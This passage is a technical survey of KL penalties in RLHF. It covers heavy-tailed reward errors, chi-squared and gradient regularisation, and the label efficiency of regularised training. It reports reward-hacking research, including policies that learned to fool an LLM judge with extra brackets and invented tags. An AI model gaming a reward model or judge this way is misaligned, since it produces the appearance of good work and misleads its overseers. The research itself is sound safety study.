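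Whether it is finite depends on the tail of the error distribution. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a random error is larger than $x$. The distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, for every $t>0$, $e^{tx}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, which means that $\bar F(x)$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. It is *light-tailed* if $\bar F(x)$ falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed. The probability of an error above 100 is one in a million if $\bar F(x)=x^{-3}$, but about $10^{-44}$ if $\bar F(x)=e^{-x}$.

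Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty offers no protection in the heavy-tailed case. For any amount of proxy reward and any divergence above zero, some policy earns more than that amount and diverges by less.

The construction works as follows. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. Take all the responses whose proxy reward exceeds $t$ and scale up their probabilities evenly until they total $c/t$. Scale down all the others slightly to make room. The extreme responses now add at least $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the average proxy reward. The divergence is approximately

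$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. The next table shows the divergence needed to gain about ten points or more this way.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of a response above it | KL if $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ | KL if $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
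| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

At the threshold of 10,000, the policy writes ordinary responses 99.9% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes. More generally, Kwa's team prove that for any light-tailed true reward, the average true reward approaches that of the reference policy as the divergence goes to zero. All the extra proxy reward comes from error. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because at any $\beta$ the proxy reward can grow while the penalty vanishes. The closed-form solution also fails, because $Z(x)$ is infinite.

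These policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow during ordinary training, which would allow some real improvement. They are more worried about systems that adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy that already produces a few extreme responses can gain more proxy reward without exceeding the target by making those responses more extreme and letting the quality of the rest decline.

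In theory, bounding the reward removes the problem, and a developer can do this by clipping the scores. But clipping is harmful if the true reward has a heavy tail. Kwa's team give the example of an agent that trades stocks, which would then have no incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, the effect of the KL penalty depends on whether the rewards behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

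Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were both close to normally distributed. One outlier made the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

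Random samples provide little information about extremes, so the team also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average reward by 0.026 points. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a small divergence can produce a large reward.

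The result suggests that a KL penalty works well against gibberish. A policy that produced that sequence every time would lose 67 points to the penalty at $\beta=0.05$. The result is much weaker evidence that the penalty prevents padding, flattery or a confident tone, because the reference policy already writes such text fairly often, so moving towards it adds little to the penalty.

The evidence on tails is also limited. It covers two reward models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The team measured the distribution of the scores, not the errors. Light-tailed scores usually imply light-tailed errors, but the errors and the true reward could both have heavy tails that cancel in the score.

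### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa's team show that the average true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that the error is light-tailed and statistically independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper limit.

The closed-form solution shows why it helps for the reward error to be independent of the true reward. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, so $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ splits into $e^{r^*/\beta}$ times an exponential of the error. If the true reward and the error are independent, the error factor cancels when we average the true reward. The policy then earns the same true reward as one trained without the error at the same $\beta$, provided the averages are finite. The error still wastes some divergence on responses that the proxy overestimates, but overestimates are equally common among good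 and bad responses.

The three-response example does not meet this condition because the whole error falls on the worst response. Real errors probably don't meet it either. Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually falls under optimisation, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors in such experiments probably depend on quality: whatever produces a very high error also tends to make the response worse. They mention that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the public ones.

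Selecting for high proxy reward can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the reward model makes large random errors on mediocre responses and none on excellent or terrible ones. The responses with the highest proxy rewards will then nearly all be mediocre ones with large positive errors, so selecting for them will never lead to excellent responses.

### The chi-squared penalty

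The KL penalty lets rare responses become common too cheaply because it charges for the logarithm of the change in probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose charging for the change itself. Their penalty uses the *coverage coefficient*, which measures how well the reference policy's responses represent those of another policy:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

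The coefficient $C^\pi$ equals 1 when the policy matches the reference policy, and 100 when the policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time. The chi-squared divergence is $C^\pi-1$.

Labels on the reference policy's responses keep the mean squared error on those responses small. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on another policy's responses is at most the square root of $C^\pi$ times that mean squared error. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.25$, the mean squared error is 0.04 and $C^\pi$ is about 41, so the bound is 1.28, which matches the actual error to two decimal places.

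If we subtract $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(C^\pi-1)$ from the proxy reward in place of the KL penalty, the best policy becomes

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=1+\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta}$$

as long as no probability comes out negative. The score now raises the probability in a straight line and not exponentially. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a chi-squared penalty lets a response become at most 11 times as likely as before, whereas a KL penalty allows a factor of up to about 22,000.

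In the three-response example at $\beta=0.25$, response C has a probability of 6.5% under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 64% under KL, and the average true reward is 0.72 instead of 0.30. Equal values of $\beta$ don't mean equally strong penalties, so it is fairer to compare the highest average true reward each penalty reaches at any $\beta$, which is 0.87 for chi-squared and 0.63 for KL. The chi-squared penalty can still fail if it is weak enough, and at $\beta=0.01$ the policy produces only C.

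The chi-squared penalty also slows progress towards responses that are rare but good. If C deserved its score of 2, then at $\beta=0.25$ the KL-penalised policy would earn an average true reward of 1.58, and the chi-squared policy only 0.85. Huang, Zhan and colleagues include this effect in their theoretical guarantee as a loss of up to $\beta$ times the coverage coefficient of the policy one hopes to match. A smaller $\beta$ reduces that loss but increases the loss from reward errors. The best $\beta$ depends on the true reward and on coefficients that nobody knows in advance, and they have no method for finding it from data.

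They also give an example in which a KL penalty fails however many labels there are. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. One has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, as do all the remaining responses. There is a fair chance that no labelled pair includes either rare response, so the reward model may rank the wrong one highest. With 1,000 labels and $\beta=0.072$, DPO then gives that response a probability of one half, a thousand times its reference probability. Doubling $\beta$ reduces this to about 3%, but they also describe a more elaborate case in which DPO does badly at every $\beta$.

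Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's summary to a baseline summary.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
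| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual DPO settings (first row), there is no clear difference between χPO and DPO. Longer training or a badly chosen $\beta$ does much less harm to χPO. Some of this is expected, because χPO keeps the policy closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the same penalty from a different direction. They call a proxy reasonable if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's responses. They then prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward:

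$$\frac{\Delta r^*}{\sigma^*}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta\hat r}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C^\pi-1)}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in average reward from the reference policy, and $\sigma^*$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards on the reference policy's responses. For the KL-penalised policy at $\beta=1$ in the three-response example, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.021, and the actual gain is 0.027. At $\beta=0.25$, it allows a loss of up to 0.34, and the actual loss is 0.30. A developer would have to estimate $\rho$ from human judgements to use the formula.

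In one RLHF experiment, which used a gold reward model as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94, but this difference is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The researchers also chose the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which isn't possible outside a simulation.

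Laidlaw and colleagues' results on longer tasks give a clearer reason to distrust the usual penalty, which is on divergence between individual actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy can stay close to the reference policy at every step by giving slightly less insulin and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They found that the usual penalty brought no improvement over the reference policy there, but that penalising divergence between the situations the policies reached did bring one. The two penalties are the same for a single response to a single prompt, but they would differ for a model that holds a long conversation or uses tools.

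### Limiting the damage without repairing the proxy

A penalty on distance does not change the reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues object to KL penalties because they restrict the optimisation of a wrong objective without correcting it, and also block some real improvements. In the three-response example, no value of $\beta$ lowers the reward model's score for C relative to its score for A.

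Their alternative changes the reward. They assume that the true scores lie within a total distance $\delta$ of the proxy scores, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is the gap between a policy and the best policy for the true scores. The resulting policy spreads its probability over the responses with the highest scores, and spreads it more widely as $\delta$ grows. In practice, the method adds a bonus to some responses' scores during training. Because $\delta$ increases with the KL divergence, a rising divergence is still a sign that the scores have become less reliable.

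In experiments with a gold reward model, this method, which minimises the worst-case regret, reached a peak true reward of 1.43. PPO reached 1.20, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt, reached 1.27. A method that maximised the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, so caution alone doesn't ensure a high true reward.

The objection also applies in part to the alternative, since hedging adds no information about which scores are wrong. The ideal regret-minimising policy also ignores the reference probabilities. In the three-response example, its average true reward is at most 0.5 for every $\delta$, whereas the untrained reference policy earns 0.595. The practical algorithm samples from the current policy, so it doesn't move this far from the reference policy. But the example shows that the low reference probability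 of C was useful evidence, though only a human label on C would correct its score.

### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

Some developers loosen the penalty during training by periodically making the current policy the new reference policy. The closed-form solution predicts that these *reference resets* have the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ again, so after $i$ rounds the best policy is the same as with a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$. In the three-response example, four rounds at $\beta=1$ would lead to the last row of the first table, where the true reward has collapsed.

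Experiments by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contradict this prediction. They trained four policies to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the results with human summaries. With GRPO and a fixed reference policy, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 62.2% of comparisons. Resetting the reference policy during training raised this to 78.1%. Resets also raised the win rate of a larger Pythia model from 68.5% to 76.4% and that of a small Qwen model from 54.1% to 70.2%, but made no difference for a larger Qwen model. None of the weaker fixed penalties they tried on the smaller Pythia model matched the resets.

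The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, but these results suggest that how training gets there also matters. Ackermann and colleagues explain the results by how the reward varies near the policy. In each round, the gradient grows sharply, then shrinks after the reward has levelled off. As the gradient shrinks, the policy becomes less sensitive to small changes in its parameters, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses.

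One argument is that a wrong reward model often has narrow peaks, where a small change in a response produces a large jump in score. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, such a jump must be an error. Training that avoids narrow peaks therefore avoids some errors.

*Gradient regularisation* does this directly and needs no KL penalty. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective, which steers the policy towards regions where the reward is flat. To estimate the extra term, the algorithm takes a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference. On the team's hardware, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

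The table compares it with a KL penalty for Qwen 2.5 policies. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference responses, and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the labels and did the final judging. The GSM8K figures are accuracy on school mathematics problems. For GSM8K, the training reward came from either a rule that checked the answer and its format or a small language model judge.

| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
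|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

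The last row is good evidence that a KL penalty can prevent severe failure. In these judge experiments, the smaller policy trained without a penalty learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell almost to zero. But when the answers were checked by a rule, which is much harder to fool, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points.

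Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the theory behind it covers only a simplified setting with continuous responses. It also doesn't cover errors that are broad and smooth. If a reward model adds a little to the score for every extra sentence, there is no narrow peak to avoid. The team warn that the method could steer training towards a flat region where the scores are wrong, though they didn't see this happen.

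### When the penalty is too strong

A stronger KL penalty can limit the harm from reward errors, but it can also stop the model from improving. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems until its score on separate competition problems peaked and was about to fall. They then continued training from that point with different KL penalties, using the peak model as the reference policy. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the score still declined, but later. With $\beta=1$, the score stayed stable, but the model stopped improving. When they used the original model as the reference policy instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

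The reward in this experiment came from checking final answers, so the decline wasn't due to a wrong reward model. The policy was learning behaviors that worked on the training problems and failed on new ones. The result shows a weakness of the KL penalty that would also matter when the reward is wrong, but it doesn't show that the penalty fails against reward errors.

The KL penalty penalizes the policy only lightly for dropping responses, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an average over the responses that the trained policy still produces. If the reference policy uses ten methods equally often and the trained policy keeps only one, the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.23 points, whether the policy keeps the best method or the worst. The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, would be infinite. Huang, Wu and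 colleagues found that stronger penalties reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ sharply and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ much less.

They replace the penalty with correct solutions sampled from the reference policy. For each training problem, they add one such solution to the group that the current policy learns from, which keeps older solution methods in use. Scores on the competition problems then kept rising, whereas the KL penalty had either delayed the decline or stopped progress.

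## Why the KL penalty can reduce the labels needed

Besides limiting the damage from reward errors, the KL penalty can reduce the number of comparisons people must make. It limits how far a policy with a small value gap can differ from the best policy. Such a policy's responses must include most of what the best policy would write, so labels on them are informative. The proven savings can be large at moderate $\beta$, but they vanish when $\beta$ is very small.

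### Coverage of the best policy

Suppose people label responses from a policy $\pi$, which need not be the reference policy. The coverage coefficient of the best policy $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi^*|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right]$$

This is the coefficient behind the chi-squared penalty, with the data-collecting policy in place of the reference policy. The best policy $\pi^*$ is the one with the highest regularised value, so it depends on $\beta$. If the best policy gives one of two possible answers 60% of the time and $\pi$ gives it 6% of the time, the coefficient is about 6.2.

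Coverage affects how many labels the reward model needs. The model's mean squared error on the kind of responses that people compared shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled comparisons. With better coverage, more of this accuracy carries over to the best policy's responses, by the same Cauchy-Schwarz bound that supports the chi-squared penalty.

A cautious learner needs accuracy only on the best policy's responses. Huang and colleagues rely on a method called RPO, which considers the reward functions that fit the labels well and picks the policy with the highest value under the least favourable of them. Under that test, the chosen policy scores at least as well as $\pi^*$. It can therefore fall short of $\pi^*$ only by as much as the labels leave the value of $\pi^*$ uncertain. Apart from logarithmic factors, the value gap is at most of order

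$$e^{2R}\,\frac{C(\pi^*|\pi)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. If the coverage coefficient doubles, the same guarantee takes four times as many labels.

### From a small value gap to good coverage

Nobody can compute $C(\pi^*|\pi)$ during training, because $\pi^*$ is unknown. Huang's team prove, as Lemma 3.1 of their paper, that the value gap of $\pi$ limits it. The proof starts from the closed-form solution for the best policy, which implies that

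$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The coverage coefficient also measures distance between the two policies, since it equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi^*$ from $\pi$. The KL divergence here is that of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, the opposite direction, and the two measures can be very different. Suppose $\pi$ matches $\pi^*$ except that it never gives a response that $\pi^*$ gives 1% of the time. The KL divergence is then $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, so the value gap at $\beta=0.5$ is only 0.005. The coverage coefficient is infinite, because $\pi$ never produces that response and so labellers will never see it.

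Bounded rewards rule this case out. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the normalising constant $Z(x)$ in the closed-form solution lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$. The best policy therefore keeps every response's probability within a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$ of its reference probability. The same is true of the optimal policy for any reward model whose scores lie in that range. Huang's team discard any candidate policy that breaks this limit, since it can't be the best one. The probabilities that any two remaining policies give the same response differ by at most a factor of $e^{2R/\beta}$.

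This limit makes it possible to compare the two distances response by response. Write $t$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi(y|x)$. Because each policy's probabilities sum to one,

$$C(\pi^*|\pi)-1=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(t-1)^2\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[t-1-\log t\big]$$

Dividing the first bracket by the second gives $\kappa(t)=(t-1)^2/(t-1-\log t)$. This function increases with $t$, so it is largest at the largest ratio allowed. It follows that

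$$C(\pi^*|\pi)\le 1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta}$$

The factor $\kappa(t)$ is about 2 when $t$ is close to 1 and about $t$ when $t$ is large. As the value gap goes to zero, the coverage coefficient goes to 1.

The result fails without a penalty ($\beta=0$). Huang and colleagues give the example of one response with reward $R$ and several others with reward $R-2\varepsilon$. The best policy always gives the first response. A policy that always gives one of the others has a value gap of only $2\varepsilon$, which can be as small as we like. But its coverage coefficient is infinite because it never gives the best response, so people would not see that response however many outputs they labeled.

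The KL penalty changes which policies count as nearly optimal. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.01. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives the better response 52.5% of the time. With the penalty, a policy that always gives the worse response has a value gap of 0.074, over seven times the difference in reward. The reference policy, which gives each response half the time, has a gap of about 0.0001 and a coverage coefficient of 1.002.

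In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner often has to try actions that look poor, in case they are good. With a KL penalty, a policy that is close enough to optimal is also a good source of responses to label.

### Coverage in the three-response example

In the three-response example, A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 2. The next table compares the reference policy with the policy trained on the faulty reward model, either of which could write the responses for people to label. The last column is the upper limit from the lemma with $R=2$, the smallest range that includes C's wrong score.

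| $\beta$ | Policy that writes the responses | Value gap | Coverage coefficient | Upper limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reference | 0.050 | 1.27 | about 300 |
| 0.5 | Trained on the faulty scores | 0.193 | 1.14 | about 1,150 |
| 0.25 | Reference | 0.110 | 2.27 | about 3.9 million |
| 0.25 | Trained on the faulty scores | 1.025 | 2.78 | about 36 million |

At $\beta=0.5$, the trained policy has almost four times the value gap of the reference policy, but it covers the best policy better. It loses value because it gives response C 13% of the time. Coverage depends on how often it gives A and B, which make up nearly all of the best policy's responses. The trained policy gives each 87% as often as the best policy does, while the reference policy gives A only about half as often. Since the number of labels grows with the square of the coverage coefficient, the guarantee for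 the reference policy needs about 23% more labels than the one for the trained policy.

At $\beta=0.25$, the trained policy gives C 64% of the time, so it gives A and B only 36% as often as the best policy does. It is now worse to sample from than the reference policy, because its guarantee requires about 49% more labels.

A small enough value gap guarantees good coverage, but the policy with the smaller gap does not always have the better coverage. The effect of a reward model's errors again depends on whether its scores are used as the objective or to guide sampling. At $\beta=0.5$, using the faulty scores as the objective gives a policy with a lower regularised value than the untrained one, but using them to guide sampling improves the sample slightly.

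The lemma's limits are hundreds to millions of times too high here. Most of the excess comes from assuming the largest ratio that bounded rewards allow. At $\beta=0.5$ that ratio is $e^8$, about 2,981, but the largest actual ratio between the best policy and the trained one is 1.15. Putting 1.15 into the same formula gives a limit of 1.85.

Huang's team also prove a bound that uses the reward errors directly. For a single prompt and a policy trained to the optimum on $\hat r$, it implies

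$$C(\pi^*|\pi)\le\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[e^{|\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)|/\beta}\big]\Big)^2$$

At $\beta=0.5$ this gives 1.32, much closer to the true 1.14. The error on C is large but adds little, because the best policy gives C only 0.3% of the time. The bound isn't part of their algorithm, and a developer couldn't compute it without knowing the true reward. But it shows that a guide's errors matter for coverage when they are large and fall on responses that the best policy would often give.

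### What the lemma implies for the number of labels

The lemma also applies to data pooled from many rounds of online training. If the average value gap of the policies used so far goes to zero, the pooled responses' coverage of the best policy approaches 1. Huang and colleagues therefore use RPO to train a final policy offline on all the labels from $T$ rounds of any online method whose average gap goes to zero. After enough rounds, the final policy's value gap is of order $e^{2R}/\sqrt{T}$.

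This rate has no factor for the number of possible prompts or responses, and it depends on the size of the class of candidate policies only through a logarithm. Earlier guarantees for online RLHF multiply the label count by a measure of the class's complexity. Without the KL penalty, some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

But the number of rounds needed can be very large. It is of order $\mathcal{C}^2\kappa(e^{2R/\beta})^2/\beta^2$, where $\mathcal{C}$ measures the complexity of the policy class. With $R=1$, the factor multiplying $\mathcal{C}^2$ is about 13,000 at $\beta=0.5$ and more than $10^{19}$ at $\beta=0.1$. Huang's team describe the exponential coefficient as small because it doesn't grow with the number of prompts. That is an advantage over bounds that do, but at $\beta=0.1$ the bound still requires more labels than anyone will ever collect.

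### Why the value gap can shrink faster

Coverage is only part of the explanation. The KL penalty also changes how much value a given reward error costs, as Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, show. They write the strength of the penalty as $\eta=1/\beta$, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. In terms of $\beta$, they prove that a policy trained to the optimum on $\hat r$ has a value gap of at most

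$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_f}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big]$$

where $\pi_f$ is the optimal policy for some reward function partway between $\hat r$ and $r^*$.

The reward error appears squared, so an error ten times smaller makes the value gap a hundred times smaller. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 too high. At $\beta=0.5$, the trained policy gives that response 55% of the time, and the value gap is 0.0025. If the error is 0.01, the gap is 0.000025. Small changes in probability near the best policy reduce the value very little, just as small steps near the top of a rounded hill lose little height.

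Without the penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest score. An error of 0.1 can reverse the order of two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.09, so the policy gives the worse one and loses 0.09 in reward. An error of 0.01 can lead to a loss of 0.009, so the loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

With the KL penalty, the value gap grows with the square of the reward error. The mean squared reward error falls like $1/n$, so the value gap can also fall like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reaching a value gap of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ labels, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ without a penalty. Making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many labels instead of a hundred times as many. Earlier analyses of the penalised objective did not show this improvement because they dropped the KL terms partway through the proof.

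However, the variance is averaged over responses from $\pi_f$, and people may not have labelled similar responses. To address this, Zhao's team collect labels in two stages. In the first, people compare responses from the reference policy until the reward model's error is at most $\beta$ on every response. This takes on the order of $D^2/\beta^2$ labels, where $D^2$ measures how well the reference policy covers the possible responses. Training on this reward model gives an intermediate policy that assigns every response a probability within a factor of $e^4$ (about 55) of its probability under $\pi_f$. In the second stage, people compare responses from the intermediate policy. This stage takes on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ labels.

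The numbers of labels needed for the two stages add instead of multiplying. With $D^2=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, each stage takes 10,000 labels before constants. Multiplying the coverage number $D^2$ by $1/\varepsilon^2$ would give 100 million. The scheme also updates the sampling policy only once, which suits a project that can't keep labelers waiting while the model trains.

Its weak point is the assumption about $D^2$. The squared disagreement between any two candidate reward functions on any single response must be at most $D^2$ times their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's responses. For pairwise labels, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't count as disagreement.

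If rewards are a linear function of $d$ features, a well-chosen reference policy can keep $D^2$ close to $d$. But Huang's team object that $D$ can grow with the number of prompts. If two candidate reward functions differ only on a prompt that makes up one in a million of those sampled, $D^2$ is at least a million, and the first stage would need 100 million labels at $\beta=0.1$. This case is less realistic if the reward model generalises well from common prompts to rare ones.

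### When β is too small to help

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, every method needs at least on the order of $\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),\, 1/\varepsilon^2\}$ labels, multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the reward class. The first term is smaller only when the target value gap $\varepsilon$ is less than $\beta$, so the penalty saves labels only in that case.

For a target gap of 0.001, the rate without a penalty gives a million labels, ignoring constants. A penalty of $\beta=0.1$ reduces this to 10,000, and $\beta=0.01$ reduces it to 100,000. At $\beta=0.001$ there is no saving. Wolf's experiments use $\beta=0.0001$, where the faster rate would appear only for value gaps below 0.0001, which are far too small to notice in practice.

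### Logarithmic regret

The two-stage method depends on the reference policy covering every response reasonably well. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a second proof that doesn't need this assumption, because its method, KL-UCB, explores deliberately. KL-UCB refits the reward model after every round, then adds a bonus to each response's score. The bonus is larger for responses about which the data so far provide little information. The next policy is the closed-form solution for these raised scores, again with $\eta=1/\beta$.

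The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the raised score is above the true reward for every response. The proof can therefore replace the unknown $\pi_f$ with the policy in use. The learner collects its data from that policy, so the proof needs no separate assumption about coverage. The value gap in each round is then at most $4/\beta$ times the average squared bonus.

Squaring the bonus makes a large difference to regret. If the bonus falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, its sum over 10,000 rounds is about 200, but the sum of its squares is about 10. After a million rounds the sums are about 2,000 and 14. In general, regret grows like

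$$\frac{d_{\mathcal{R}}}{\beta}\,\log(N_{\mathcal{R}}\,T)$$

instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Here $N_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The other factor, $d_{\mathcal{R}}$, is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new data can still surprise the learner. To reach a value gap of $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ observations, multiplied by the eluder dimension and a logarithm.

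The proof covers numerical ratings with random noise, not pairwise choices. Zhao and colleagues expect the result to extend readily to preferences with existing techniques, though the extension would probably introduce a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as in their two-stage result for pairwise labels. The bonus is also hard to compute exactly for a reward model with billions of parameters, because it requires finding the two plausible reward functions that differ most on a response, relative to how much they differ on past data.

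As a sign that the theory fits practice, they note that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. This is weak evidence for an effect of the KL penalty, because these models had already learned a great deal in pretraining and the figures don't include matching runs without a penalty.

### Coverage that improves during training

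Many online systems have no exploration bonus and just label what the current policy generates. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this can work well. They study on-policy DPO, which trains each round on newly labelled pairs from the current policy.

The theory covers policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$. The features $\phi$ are fixed and training changes only $\theta$, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a network. Coverage here compares how much the features vary in the sampled responses with how much they vary in the best policy's responses. A coverage number of 10 means that, in every direction, they vary at least a tenth as much in the sampled responses.

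If the current $\theta$ is at a distance $r$ from the best policy's parameters, this coverage number is at most $e^{2r}$. At $r=3$, the bound is about 403. If the first batch of labels is large enough to halve the distance, the bound falls to about 20, and halving the distance again lowers it to about 4.5. Each batch therefore makes the next one more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round if every batch is larger than a threshold set by the initial coverage.

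Labels from a fixed starting policy don't improve in this way. The team prove that with such labels, the parameter error can't shrink faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$ in the worst case, where $C$ is the initial coverage number. Poor initial coverage therefore multiplies the number of labels needed at every level of precision, whereas on-policy sampling mostly confines this effect to the early rounds.

They summarise the difference as order $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels for on-policy DPO and $C/\varepsilon^2$ for offline learning. The logarithm can't be the full count of human labels for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$. Whichever policy wrote the responses, a Bradley-Terry label is random, like a coin flip, and estimating a coin's bias to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips. The logarithm makes more sense as the number of rounds needed to overcome poor initial coverage.

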